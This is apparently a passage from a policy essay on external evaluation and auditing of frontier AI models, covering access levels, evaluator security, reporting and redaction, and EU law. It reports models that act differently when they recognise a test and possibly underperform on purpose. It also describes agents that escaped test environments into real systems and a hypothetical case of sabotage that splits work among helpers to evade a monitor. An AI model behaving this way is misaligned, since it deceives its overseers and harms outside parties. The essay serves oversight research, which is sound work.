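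| AAL-3 | Years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to a limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | The company may be trying to deceive, but its chips and the cryptographic tools are sound |

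The levels differ most in how they treat deception. An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss fraud. At AAL-3, auditors track where the company's computing power went, so that a secret training run would leave a gap in the accounts. At AAL-4, they add logs that would reveal tampering, several teams that work independently, and rewards for whistleblowers who reveal hidden computers. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They say in their summary that AAL-4 can rule out significant deception, but later concede, more believably, that compromised chips or an unknown method of evasion could defeat it.

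METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which depended on the company's good faith, are on the trusting side of this divide.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Leading developers could afford an audit at any level, so a shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle.

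They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. To limit the inaccuracy that Shlegeris warned of, they would have someone else arbitrate disputes over access. An auditor could also report what the company refused to show and let readers draw their own conclusions.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can mislead an evaluator even if its developer is honest. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with Brundage's institute AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume that models can recognise tests and that this affects every black-box result.

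In an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model, researchers edited the model's written reasoning. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3 behaved better partly because it thought it was being tested. The experiment required the ability to edit the model's written reasoning, which ordinary customers don't have, but it didn't require access to the model's internal computations.

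Anthropic's work on its Mythos Preview model is better evidence for white-box access. The model mentioned being tested at a rate of 0.8%, but Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity put the rate of unspoken suspicion at 6.5%. The second figure is uncertain because the tools used in this analysis can misread a model. But if that figure is even roughly right, an evaluator who counts only what a model writes, as the UK institute did with GPT-5 and three Claude models, will miss most cases.

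Apollo Research wants evaluators to have, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's intermediate activations, which are the values it computes while producing an answer. Charnock and colleagues put full access to activations at their highest and most experimental level, so the two proposals differ on what evaluators need now. Apollo also wants outsiders to be able to suppress a model's awareness of tests if the developer's staff can. Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

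These requests reflect a general rule that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators had, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it. The rule doesn't have to be rewritten each time researchers invent a new technique. But outside evaluators would have to know what the developer's evaluators used, and a developer that never examined its own model's internals would not have to give outsiders access to them.

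### How a reassuring result could be wrong

Suppose an evaluator gives a new model 50 difficult hacking tasks through an ordinary interface. The model solves none of them, and the evaluator reports no evidence that it could carry out a serious cyberattack. The report is accurate, but the model could still be dangerous:

| What went wrong | What would reveal it | Lowest level that provides it |
|---|---|---|
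| The model refused, or a filter blocked its answers | A version without safety training, with filters off | AL1 |
| The model failed on purpose and wrote down its plan | The raw chain of thought | AL1 |
| The model succeeds rarely, and the evaluator made too few attempts | More attempts, or the probabilities behind its answers | AL1 for attempts, AL2 for probabilities |
| The ability is there, but ordinary prompts don't bring it out | Fine-tuning | AL2 |
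| The model recognised the test and kept quiet about it | Inspecting and altering its internal computations | AL3 |
| The developer released a different version from the one tested | Checking the deployed system | AAL-2 |
| The developer has a stronger model that it never disclosed | Accounts of all its computing power | AAL-3 |

Evaluators can easily miss rare successes. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator that makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures, while a criminal who makes 10,000 should expect about ten successes. With access to the model's probabilities, the evaluator can estimate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works best for short answers, since a long attack can succeed in many ways.

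For fine-tuning, the evaluator would train the model on some solved hacking tasks and then give it new ones. A large improvement after brief training suggests the ability was already there. If the improvement takes a lot of training, the evaluator may have taught the model something new, which matters less unless attackers could do the same.

The evaluator could check for a model that hides its suspicions by suppressing the internal signs that the model recognises a test, then running the tasks again. If the score rises, the model was probably holding back. If the score stays the same, the evaluator has learned less, because the suppression may not have worked.

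More access to the tested model would not help with the last two problems in the table, because an evaluator could know everything about that model without knowing what else the company was running.

### Access fitted to purpose

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, opposes giving evaluators more than a particular assessment needs. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three purposes: confirming the developer's own work, testing the model with independent methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. An assessor confirming a result might need the original test documents and a nearly identical model, while one using independent methods needs more time with the model. The Forum thinks targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold.

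This is sensible up to a point. A biologist scoring a model's advice on viruses doesn't need its gradients, and every extra person who holds a secret might leak it. But the developer usually judges how far a model is from a threshold by its own tests. If those tests missed something, the developer would conclude that the model needed only a light check, which would be less likely to find the mistake.

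The two sides disagree most about models without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says a representative model and existing documents may be enough for independent testing, and that a version with limited safety training could "potentially be helpful". Charnock and colleagues include such a version at their lowest level. They are right if the purpose is to find out what a model can do, because a model may refuse tasks it is able to do.

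### Security on the evaluator's side

The fullest account of what developers risk comes from Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the think tank RUSI. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts. The authors identify seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- theft of the knowledge needed to rebuild it
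- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen passwords or keys
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. Ordinary queries are among the least dangerous, though someone who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation of the model. They describe their ratings as indicative, some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the examples don't involve evaluators. In one example that does involve outside researchers, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved applicants in 2023, and the model then appeared on a public file-sharing network. That is a good reason not to hand out copies of a model, but evaluators can inspect a model's internals without taking a copy.

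METR's two security incidents in 2026 show how an evaluator's own defences can fail. METR (2026) reports that before a theft in March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server, and a flaw in an AI-written app turned off its login check. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key it used to reach a developer's public models, then used the key to take about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its normal work uses enormous amounts of credit and this key had no spending limit. The damage went no further because the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

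METR's separation of sensitive material worked less well in May, when the attackers may have been looking for access to frontier models. A bug in METR's public transcript viewer gave access to a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but METR had mistakenly put some data from sensitive models there. An outside researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. METR has since moved its public applications to a separate environment and hired a security lead.

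METR had strict confidentiality rules before the May incident, and its new staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR warns them against confirming that it lacks access to a model, because people could then work out by elimination which models it can access. The incident shows that one misplaced file can undo such rules. It supports the Frontier Model Forum's demand that evaluators prove their security first, although developers have security problems too. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

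Hurel and colleagues focus on people who abuse access or make mistakes, and mostly set aside models that misbehave. That gap looked more serious by the summer. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its testing partners, Irregular, had accidentally connected a hacking test to the internet. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet while using a third party's test environment and got into the systems of three organisations.

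In a test at the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the model's cyber filters. Evaluators can turn off filters even at AL1, the lowest level of access, so that level is not necessarily safe for people outside the test. Evaluators still need to turn off filters to measure what a model can do, but they should isolate these tests much more carefully. OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access and reduced safeguards.

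### Keeping secrets on both sides

Evaluators can work with a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The evaluator submits an analysis to run on those servers and receives only the results. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access.

A secure enclave gives more protection. This sealed part of a computer runs a program on data from both sides without showing either side the other's. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that no customer used. Cryptographers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a developer prove a statement about a model without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient before developers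 can rely on them at scale.

Simpler methods include temporary accounts, reading rooms at the developer's offices, and "clean teams", which are small groups who see the secrets but take no part in decisions where they could misuse them. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but said it was unfeasible at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since brought METR staff into their offices, so at least some on-site work is feasible when a developer wants it.

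Evaluators also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* formally defines this as a mutual privacy problem. Let P be the information one side wants to keep private and R the information it needs from the other, with subscripts M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. The problem exists when P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty, meaning each side needs something the other wants to hide.

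The evaluator's main secret is its test. Questions sent through a developer's interface could end up in the next model's training data, so the organisers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept another set back. Questions about cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves. Even a developer that knew only the scoring method could build a model to satisfy it.

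Keeping evaluators' tests secret from developers conflicts with some of the security measures that Hurel and colleagues recommend. They want sessions to be logged and developers to review patterns of queries for signs of theft, but a developer that reads the queries also learns the test. An automatic monitor inside an enclave might flag suspicious queries to the developer and hide the rest. METR's team at Anthropic works on company laptops, which presumably makes it difficult to keep a test secret from the company.

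### What developers have tried

The proposals do not yet share a vocabulary. Hurel and colleagues borrowed the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, but moved the raw chain of thought and the model's standing instructions from AL1 to AL2. A developer that announced "AL1 access" could therefore mean access with or without those two items.

Developers have provided most of what AL1 contains, though seldom all together or for 20 business days. For example, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, along with its raw chain of thought. Developers have also provided parts of AL2. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models and see word probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have shared details of their safety filters with the British and American government institutes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box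 access on a closed model.

Brundage and colleagues judged that some assessments had reached AAL-1 by then, and thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026. METR's pilot with four companies and its acceleration assessment at Anthropic came close to AAL-2 in some ways, since both used internal records to answer questions about whole companies. But METR accepted some important information without verifying it, whereas an AAL-2 auditor should base its conclusions on evidence it has gathered directly. METR's embedded team could stay long enough to gather more evidence directly, but it lacks the authority to examine anything it chooses, which auditors would have at AAL-3.

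## Proposed standards for how evaluators should report

The public learns only what an evaluator reports, however much the evaluator sees inside a company. Several groups have proposed rules for these reports, and those for describing a test are fairly well developed. The biggest gap is in the rules for what an evaluator should do with a finding too urgent to wait for a report.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the conditions evaluators work under: their independence, access and transparency. STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) covers how evaluations are written up, and began with tests for chemical and biological dangers. METR's *Careers* page lists both among the standards METR has contributed to. Both kinds of standard are necessary, because an independent evaluator can still publish a score that nobody can interpret, and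 a well-documented test may address only the questions the developer wanted answered.

### Independence

Anthropic wants evaluators that don't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Operational independence is hard to achieve while the developer controls access.

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the reports they affect. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, so that readers can judge the likely bias and decide whether they want someone else to repeat the test. The report is the right place for these disclosures because few readers will look up an evaluator's general policy.

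Ties to governments can matter too. The UK AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help. These ties are less worrying than money from a developer, but METR should mention them in any report that reflects on how well either body is doing its job.

### Describing a test

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model correctly answered 83 of 100 questions about hacking. The Canadian AI Safety Institute would also want the report to cover at least the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest.

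The number of attempts allowed and the method of grading can change what a score means. A test that allows one attempt per question may represent an ordinary user well, but not an attacker who rephrases a request hundreds of times. If another AI model graded the answers, readers need to know which model it was, what instructions it had and how thoroughly people checked its grades.

The institute also wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval. For 83 correct answers out of 100, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scored 87 might be no better. Whether the intervals overlap is only a rough guide to whether the models differ. If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question, which is more likely to detect a real difference.

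The July 2026 *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more detail on running the test. The network, whose ten members include Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model's answers and of any AI grader's judgements. It also asks them to record the model's version and provider, whether its safeguards were on, and which settings they tried and discarded.

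The discarded settings matter because evaluators often adjust their prompts to get a model's best performance. If they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will probably be too high. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It suggests dividing a test into three parts: a handful of questions to explore with, 70 to 80% for adjusting the prompts, and 20 to 30% that nobody looks at until the end.

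Following this advice on a small test makes the final score less precise. A test of 100 questions might leave only 25 for the final score, and if the model answered 21 of those correctly, the 95% interval would run from about 65% to 94%. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and accepts that the absolute number of questions matters more. An evaluator with a small test would often do better to adjust its prompts on questions from another source.

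The network also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their experiments and a draft of the report before they get the model. This would be particularly useful for external evaluators. If a developer later talked an evaluator out of a question, or the evaluator dropped a test that gave an awkward result, readers could spot the change by comparing the report with the original plan. Evaluators should therefore publish the plan with the results.

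The network's document covers automatically graded tests, mainly of capabilities. It excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave, so it leaves out most of the work that METR and the UK institute do. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still put a misleading headline on the report. The Canadian guidance helps here, since evaluators who follow it explain where their results may not generalise.

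A more basic objection, from Cotra, is that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for talk of verification and auditing. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, for example, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those benchmarks. Even if an evaluator documented such a benchmark thoroughly, readers would learn how the score was produced but still not be sure what it meant.

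This is a good reason not to treat a complete report as proof of safety. It is also a reason for detailed reporting, because other researchers can find the fault in a method only if they can see the method. The Canadian institute expects more evaluators to adopt reporting templates, such as one from the US government's CAISI, but warns that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming.

### What evaluators should hold back

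The Canadian guidance, which UK AISI describes as "a case for maximum transparency", starts from a presumption of openness but allows three kinds of exception.

An evaluator may need to withhold a dataset that is dangerous in itself. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain correct instructions for making one. The evaluator can instead publish how it built and checked the dataset, along with general facts about its contents and perhaps a few harmless invented examples.

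Attack methods are also dangerous to publish. A full account of how an evaluator got around a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. A clever attacker may be able to work out the method from a partial account, so the evaluator also has to consider what readers could infer.

The remaining exception is for test questions that publication would spoil, because later models could learn the answers in training. Some evaluators add a "canary string", a distinctive text that helps people detect whether a model has trained on the test, but this doesn't keep the test out of the training data. The Canadian institute therefore wants evaluators to keep some questions private. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it has probably trained on the public ones.

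How many questions to keep private is still debated. A developer can use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training, so the institute thinks only withholding a large proportion will substantially reduce the problem.

Different audiences can receive different amounts of detail. The Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the developer. The developer may need to know everything about a weakness to fix it, so it should get a full description, but usually not the private questions that revealed the weakness.

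The Canadian guidance does not list a developer's commercial secrets among its reasons for withholding information. The guidance covers an evaluator's own choices, so the omission doesn't mean the institute thinks developers have no right to secrets. But an evaluator that leaves something out for commercial reasons shouldn't let readers assume it did so for safety.

### When the developer makes the cuts

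METR set out its current terms in October 2026 in *Our approach to working with AI companies*. Its November reports on Anthropic include two rights from those terms. METR may disclose whether the company redacted anything, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR exercises these rights in the redaction summary statement. After the developer makes its redactions, METR considers whether the evidence readers can see still supports its conclusions. If it doesn't, METR must warn them. In its pilot with four companies, METR called a statement with such a warning "qualified", a term accountants use for an audit opinion with reservations.

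The statements METR published in 2026 vary a good deal in how much they reveal:

| Report | What the statement disclosed | What readers still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, May | The companies cut nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted | How much they cut, and whether it mattered to other questions |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Anthropic cut nothing | Whether its veto had made the reviewers more cautious |
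| Review of Anthropic's automated-research section, November | The report describes every cut that was important to the conclusions | How much else Anthropic cut |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Anthropic cut most of the most informative evidence, and a table lists what METR could and could not discuss | Whether other researchers would have read that evidence the same way |

METR published the last two on the same day, under the same rights and about the same company. Its statement on the automated-research review is much milder, and someone who read only that one would have had little idea how much Anthropic had cut from the other. When an evaluator publishes related reports together, each statement should mention serious cuts to the others.

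A statement should also give the developer's reason for each cut, or at least each group of cuts. In METR's report, Anthropic justified its cuts by citing the risk of accelerating other developers, but White also called the information "highly commercially sensitive" in a letter to Parliament. If Anthropic had to label its cuts by reason, readers could see how many it justified by competition alone.

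A developer could still give the more respectable reason every time, even with labels. But METR could object to a label it thought was wrong, which would be easier than arguing that a company has no right to keep something secret.

### One finding under three sets of terms

A hypothetical example shows why these terms matter. Suppose an evaluator tries 40 times to sneak sabotage past a developer's internal monitoring system, and the system misses 12 of the attempts. In all 12, the evaluator's agent had split the work among several helpers. The evaluator also learns that the developer has known about this weakness since March and hasn't fixed it.

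| The developer's rights | What the report might contain | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| A veto, which it uses | There is no report | Nothing, not even that there was a test |
| A veto, which it threatens to use | "We tested the monitoring system and suggested improvements, which the developer is considering." | There was a test, and the system is imperfect |
| A right to redact, with a redaction summary statement | "Agents could evade monitoring often enough to raise our estimate of the risk. The developer removed the rate, the method and other relevant facts. Our conclusion depends on them." | There is a serious weakness, and important evidence is missing |
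| No right to veto or redact | "The system missed 12 of 40 attempts (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 45%). The developer has known of this weakness since March. We are withholding the method until there is a fix." | How bad the weakness is, how sure the evaluator is, and how slowly the developer responded |

Under the threat of a veto, the evaluator might agree to write the sentence because it is true, but the same sentence could equally well describe a trivial fault.

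The redacted version is much better because readers can see from it that they should worry. It still omits the delay since March, which might embarrass the developer more than anything else in the report and would be of little use to an attacker. A developer allowed to redact any non-public fact can remove the delay, but one limited to a few categories, such as customer data and model architecture, would have trouble finding a category that covered it.

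The evaluator with a full publication right also keeps the method secret, for the reason the Canadian institute gives. Readers lose the same detail as under a redaction, but the decision is made by someone with no product to protect. The evaluator could also leave out the delay, perhaps in the hope of being invited back. A publication right doesn't prevent that, so a reporting standard should require evaluators to include any fact that significantly affects their view of the developer's safeguards, unless publishing it would be dangerous.

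### Reporting flaws

Software security researchers have a well-established way to report flaws, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The prospect of publication gives the maker a reason to hurry. METR benefited from a private report of this kind in 2026, when an outside researcher told it about the bug that had exposed its database.

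At a workshop in October 2024, researchers discussed how far AI was from having anything like software security's established ways to report flaws, legal protection for people who report them, and bounties for useful reports. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence complained that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

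Coordinated disclosure needs some changes for AI models. A prompt that defeats one developer's safeguards may also work on other developers' models, so telling only the first developer can leave the others exposed. Fixes are also less certain, because a model trained to refuse one version of a request may accept another. If the model has open weights, people can keep using old copies after the developer releases a fix. An evaluator might therefore have to tell several developers at once and keep some details secret even after the disclosure deadline.

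A government institute could help distribute such reports. The Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests that evaluators could use a secure channel to send methods for defeating safeguards to the developer or to government members of the international network. An institute that received a method could check whether it worked on other models and alert their developers, so the evaluator would not have to negotiate with each company.

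People who test models without an agreement also risk breaking the developer's terms of service by looking for flaws. The company might close their accounts or take them to court. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, an account of the same workshop, records a call for legal and technical "safe harbors". Companies would agree not to sue researchers who act in good faith (the legal safe harbor) or suspend their accounts for testing (the technical one).

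Criminals might pose as researchers to get the protection, so companies could reasonably limit it to people who report flaws promptly, stay away from other users' data and don't publish dangerous details. A determined impostor could still open an account, but criminals can already do that without the protection.

Safe harbours would mostly help researchers who have no contract with the developer. They wouldn't release an evaluator inside the company from a confidentiality agreement it had signed, and statutory whistleblower protection is a separate matter.

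### Whom to warn in an emergency

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock and others, September 2026) recommends that evaluators who work inside a company assess it continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and have clear ways to take urgent concerns to someone who can act on them.

Quarterly reports would be a big improvement on a single test at launch, but they are too slow for an emergency. OpenAI's agents carried out their attack on Hugging Face in four days. If an embedded evaluator had noticed the attack in the logs on the first day, someone would have needed to phone Hugging Face immediately.

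It is not clear that the evaluator could have given a voluntary warning. OpenAI's published contract terms, for example, have no exception for one. A right to publish doesn't solve the problem, because publication is slow if the developer must first check the text for redactions, and a public report of an attack still in progress could attract other attackers. If the victim was one of the developer's customers, the developer might also argue that the victim's name was customer data.

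Developers have good reason to want evaluators to contact them first. An evaluator reading a log can easily mistake a test for a real attack, since AI companies often test models by having them attack fictional targets. The developer's staff may be able to tell the difference in minutes and, unlike the evaluator, they can shut the agents down.

But the developer can also get it wrong. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the suspicious activity. An evaluator that could report only to the developer would have had no one else to tell if it had received a similar response.

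A contract could deal with this by naming a person at the developer who must respond within a few hours. If the response didn't resolve the problem, the evaluator could contact the victim and a named government body, and tell each only what it needed to protect people. This would put few trade secrets at risk, since a company can, for example, cancel a stolen password without knowing anything about the model that stole it.

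Choosing the government body would be harder, because the developer, the evaluator and the victim may be in three different countries, and the developer may fear that an official will leak the warning or use it against the company. The parties could choose the body when they sign the contract, which is much easier than doing it during an attack.

They would also have to decide whether the evaluator is allowed or required to give a warning. Permission leaves room for judgement, but an evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill will be tempted to delay. Financial auditors have a duty to report certain things, and a similar duty would probably suit AI evaluators better than permission, because a developer could hardly blame an evaluator for giving a warning that its contract required.

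## What European and American law requires

A contract or a standard binds only the companies that accept it, but European law lets a regulator inspect a model against the developer's wishes. Most leading developers have also signed a European code that commits them to outside evaluation. In the United States, California and New York require developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but don't require them to use any. Congress was still debating a federal law in late 2026.

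The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

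Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Google signed but worried about requirements that could expose trade secrets.

European rules provide for outside evaluation in three situations:

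| | Before launch (Code) | After launch (Code) | Inspection by the Commission (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The developer, using criteria it publishes | The Commission |
| What the evaluator may see | "Adequate" access to the model and information about it | The strongest version on the market, its chain of thought, and a version with minimal safeguards | Whatever suits the purpose, up to the weights and the access employees have |
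| Who receives the findings | The developer and, subject to confidentiality, the AI Office | The developer, then anyone the evaluator chooses | The Commission |
| Penalty for the developer | None under the Code itself, but a fine if it has breached the Act | The same | A fine for refusing access |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Outside evaluation before launch

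Developers that sign the Code promise to have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before it goes on the European market. Every signatory has to consider at least four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the developer later has reason to doubt its case that the model is safe enough, it must repeat the assessment.

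This duty applies only if the company launches the model. If the company only uses the model internally, the Code calls for lighter tests during development, and the company can run these tests itself.

An evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. It's unclear how this definition applies to some common arrangements. For example, accepting free tokens may or may not make an evaluator financially dependent, and a developer that can veto publication controls what the evaluator publishes but not, strictly, what it concludes.

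The Code allows two exceptions. Under the first, a developer may skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, raise no materially different danger, and have no known difference from the earlier model that would materially increase the risk. The earlier model may have been released before the Code if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

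This makes sense for a small update, but it is a weaker test for loss of control. A new model could score no higher than the old one and still be more inclined to deceive people. The developer must take known differences into account, but one purpose of outside evaluation is to find differences the developer doesn't know about.

The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so a developer could use this exception in good faith. The developer must justify either exception to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

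### What "adequate" access means

The Code doesn't define "adequate". It lists what evaluators should get "as appropriate", including the model's activations, gradients and chain of thought, the version with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data and past test results. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A developer therefore can't refuse access just because it would rather not share. But the developer makes the first judgement about what is necessary, and it may take the security risks of deeper access into account. Researchers wrote the access levels AL1 to AL3 to match the Code and to try to make this judgement more predictable.

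The Code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. This doesn't prove a breach, because the Code's figure is only an example and other evaluators may have had longer, but Anthropic would have a hard time presenting ten days as typical of what the Code intends.

Evaluators should also get enough computing power and engineering help to fix bugs that could make a model look less capable than it is. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission. Without that rule, a secret test could stop being secret after one run.

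### The right to publish

After launch, a signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its strongest models on the market. It also promises not to sue them, cut them off or otherwise retaliate for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's published procedure for reporting flaws.

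That procedure cannot let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. The Code therefore gives evaluators a right to publish, with a deadline, and the kind of safe harbour that researchers called for in 2024. OpenAI's published contract terms require its approval for publication and set no deadline for giving it, so they would be hard to reconcile with this part of the Code if OpenAI applied them to evaluators admitted after a launch.

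Evaluators who work before launch have weaker protection, even though their findings are the ones that could still change the decision to launch. The developer must attach their reports to its own report to the AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The Code says evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, but it sets no deadline that would override a contract.

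### What the AI Office and the public learn

Developers must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. Developers acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. Developers cannot redact the report, except where national security law requires. They must update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

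The Model Report has to explain how the developer chose its external evaluators and whether their work influenced the decision to proceed. It must also describe the access and resources that both internal and external evaluators had, so the AI Office can see whether the developer gave external evaluators much less than it gave its own staff. External evaluators can send their part of this information directly to the AI Office, which helps if their account of the access they had differs from the developer's.

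The public gets much less, because a signatory must publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it. Developers often disclose more than this in the system cards they have promised to publish.

Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

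- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the developer has done about it. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report analysing the causes is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to its agents on 20 July, so if the attack counted as a serious breach, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 25 July.

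Deadlines only help if developers meet them. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. An outside evaluator with access to OpenAI's logs might have noticed the incident, but the Code requires only the developer to report. It also doesn't require anyone to warn the victim, although other laws, such as those on personal data breaches, sometimes do.

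### The Commission's power to inspect

In the spring of 2026, the Commission still had to rely on AI developers to offer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that it welcomed OpenAI's offer to let it see a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 only in September, after a process that started in spring, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

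Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to compel access. *Article 91*, as published on the European Commission's site, lets it demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92*, from the same site, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by raising an alert, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

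The European Commission can fine a developer for refusing an information request even if the developer has broken no other rule, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its recall, but it says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues".

Article 92 mentions access through an ordinary programming interface and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Developers could have disputed what that phrase covers, so in March 2026 the Commission published draft rules that listed model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the list on behalf of the Future of Life Institute,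 a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Uuk pointed out that when METR tested OpenAI's o3, it could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed, partly because METR lacked information.

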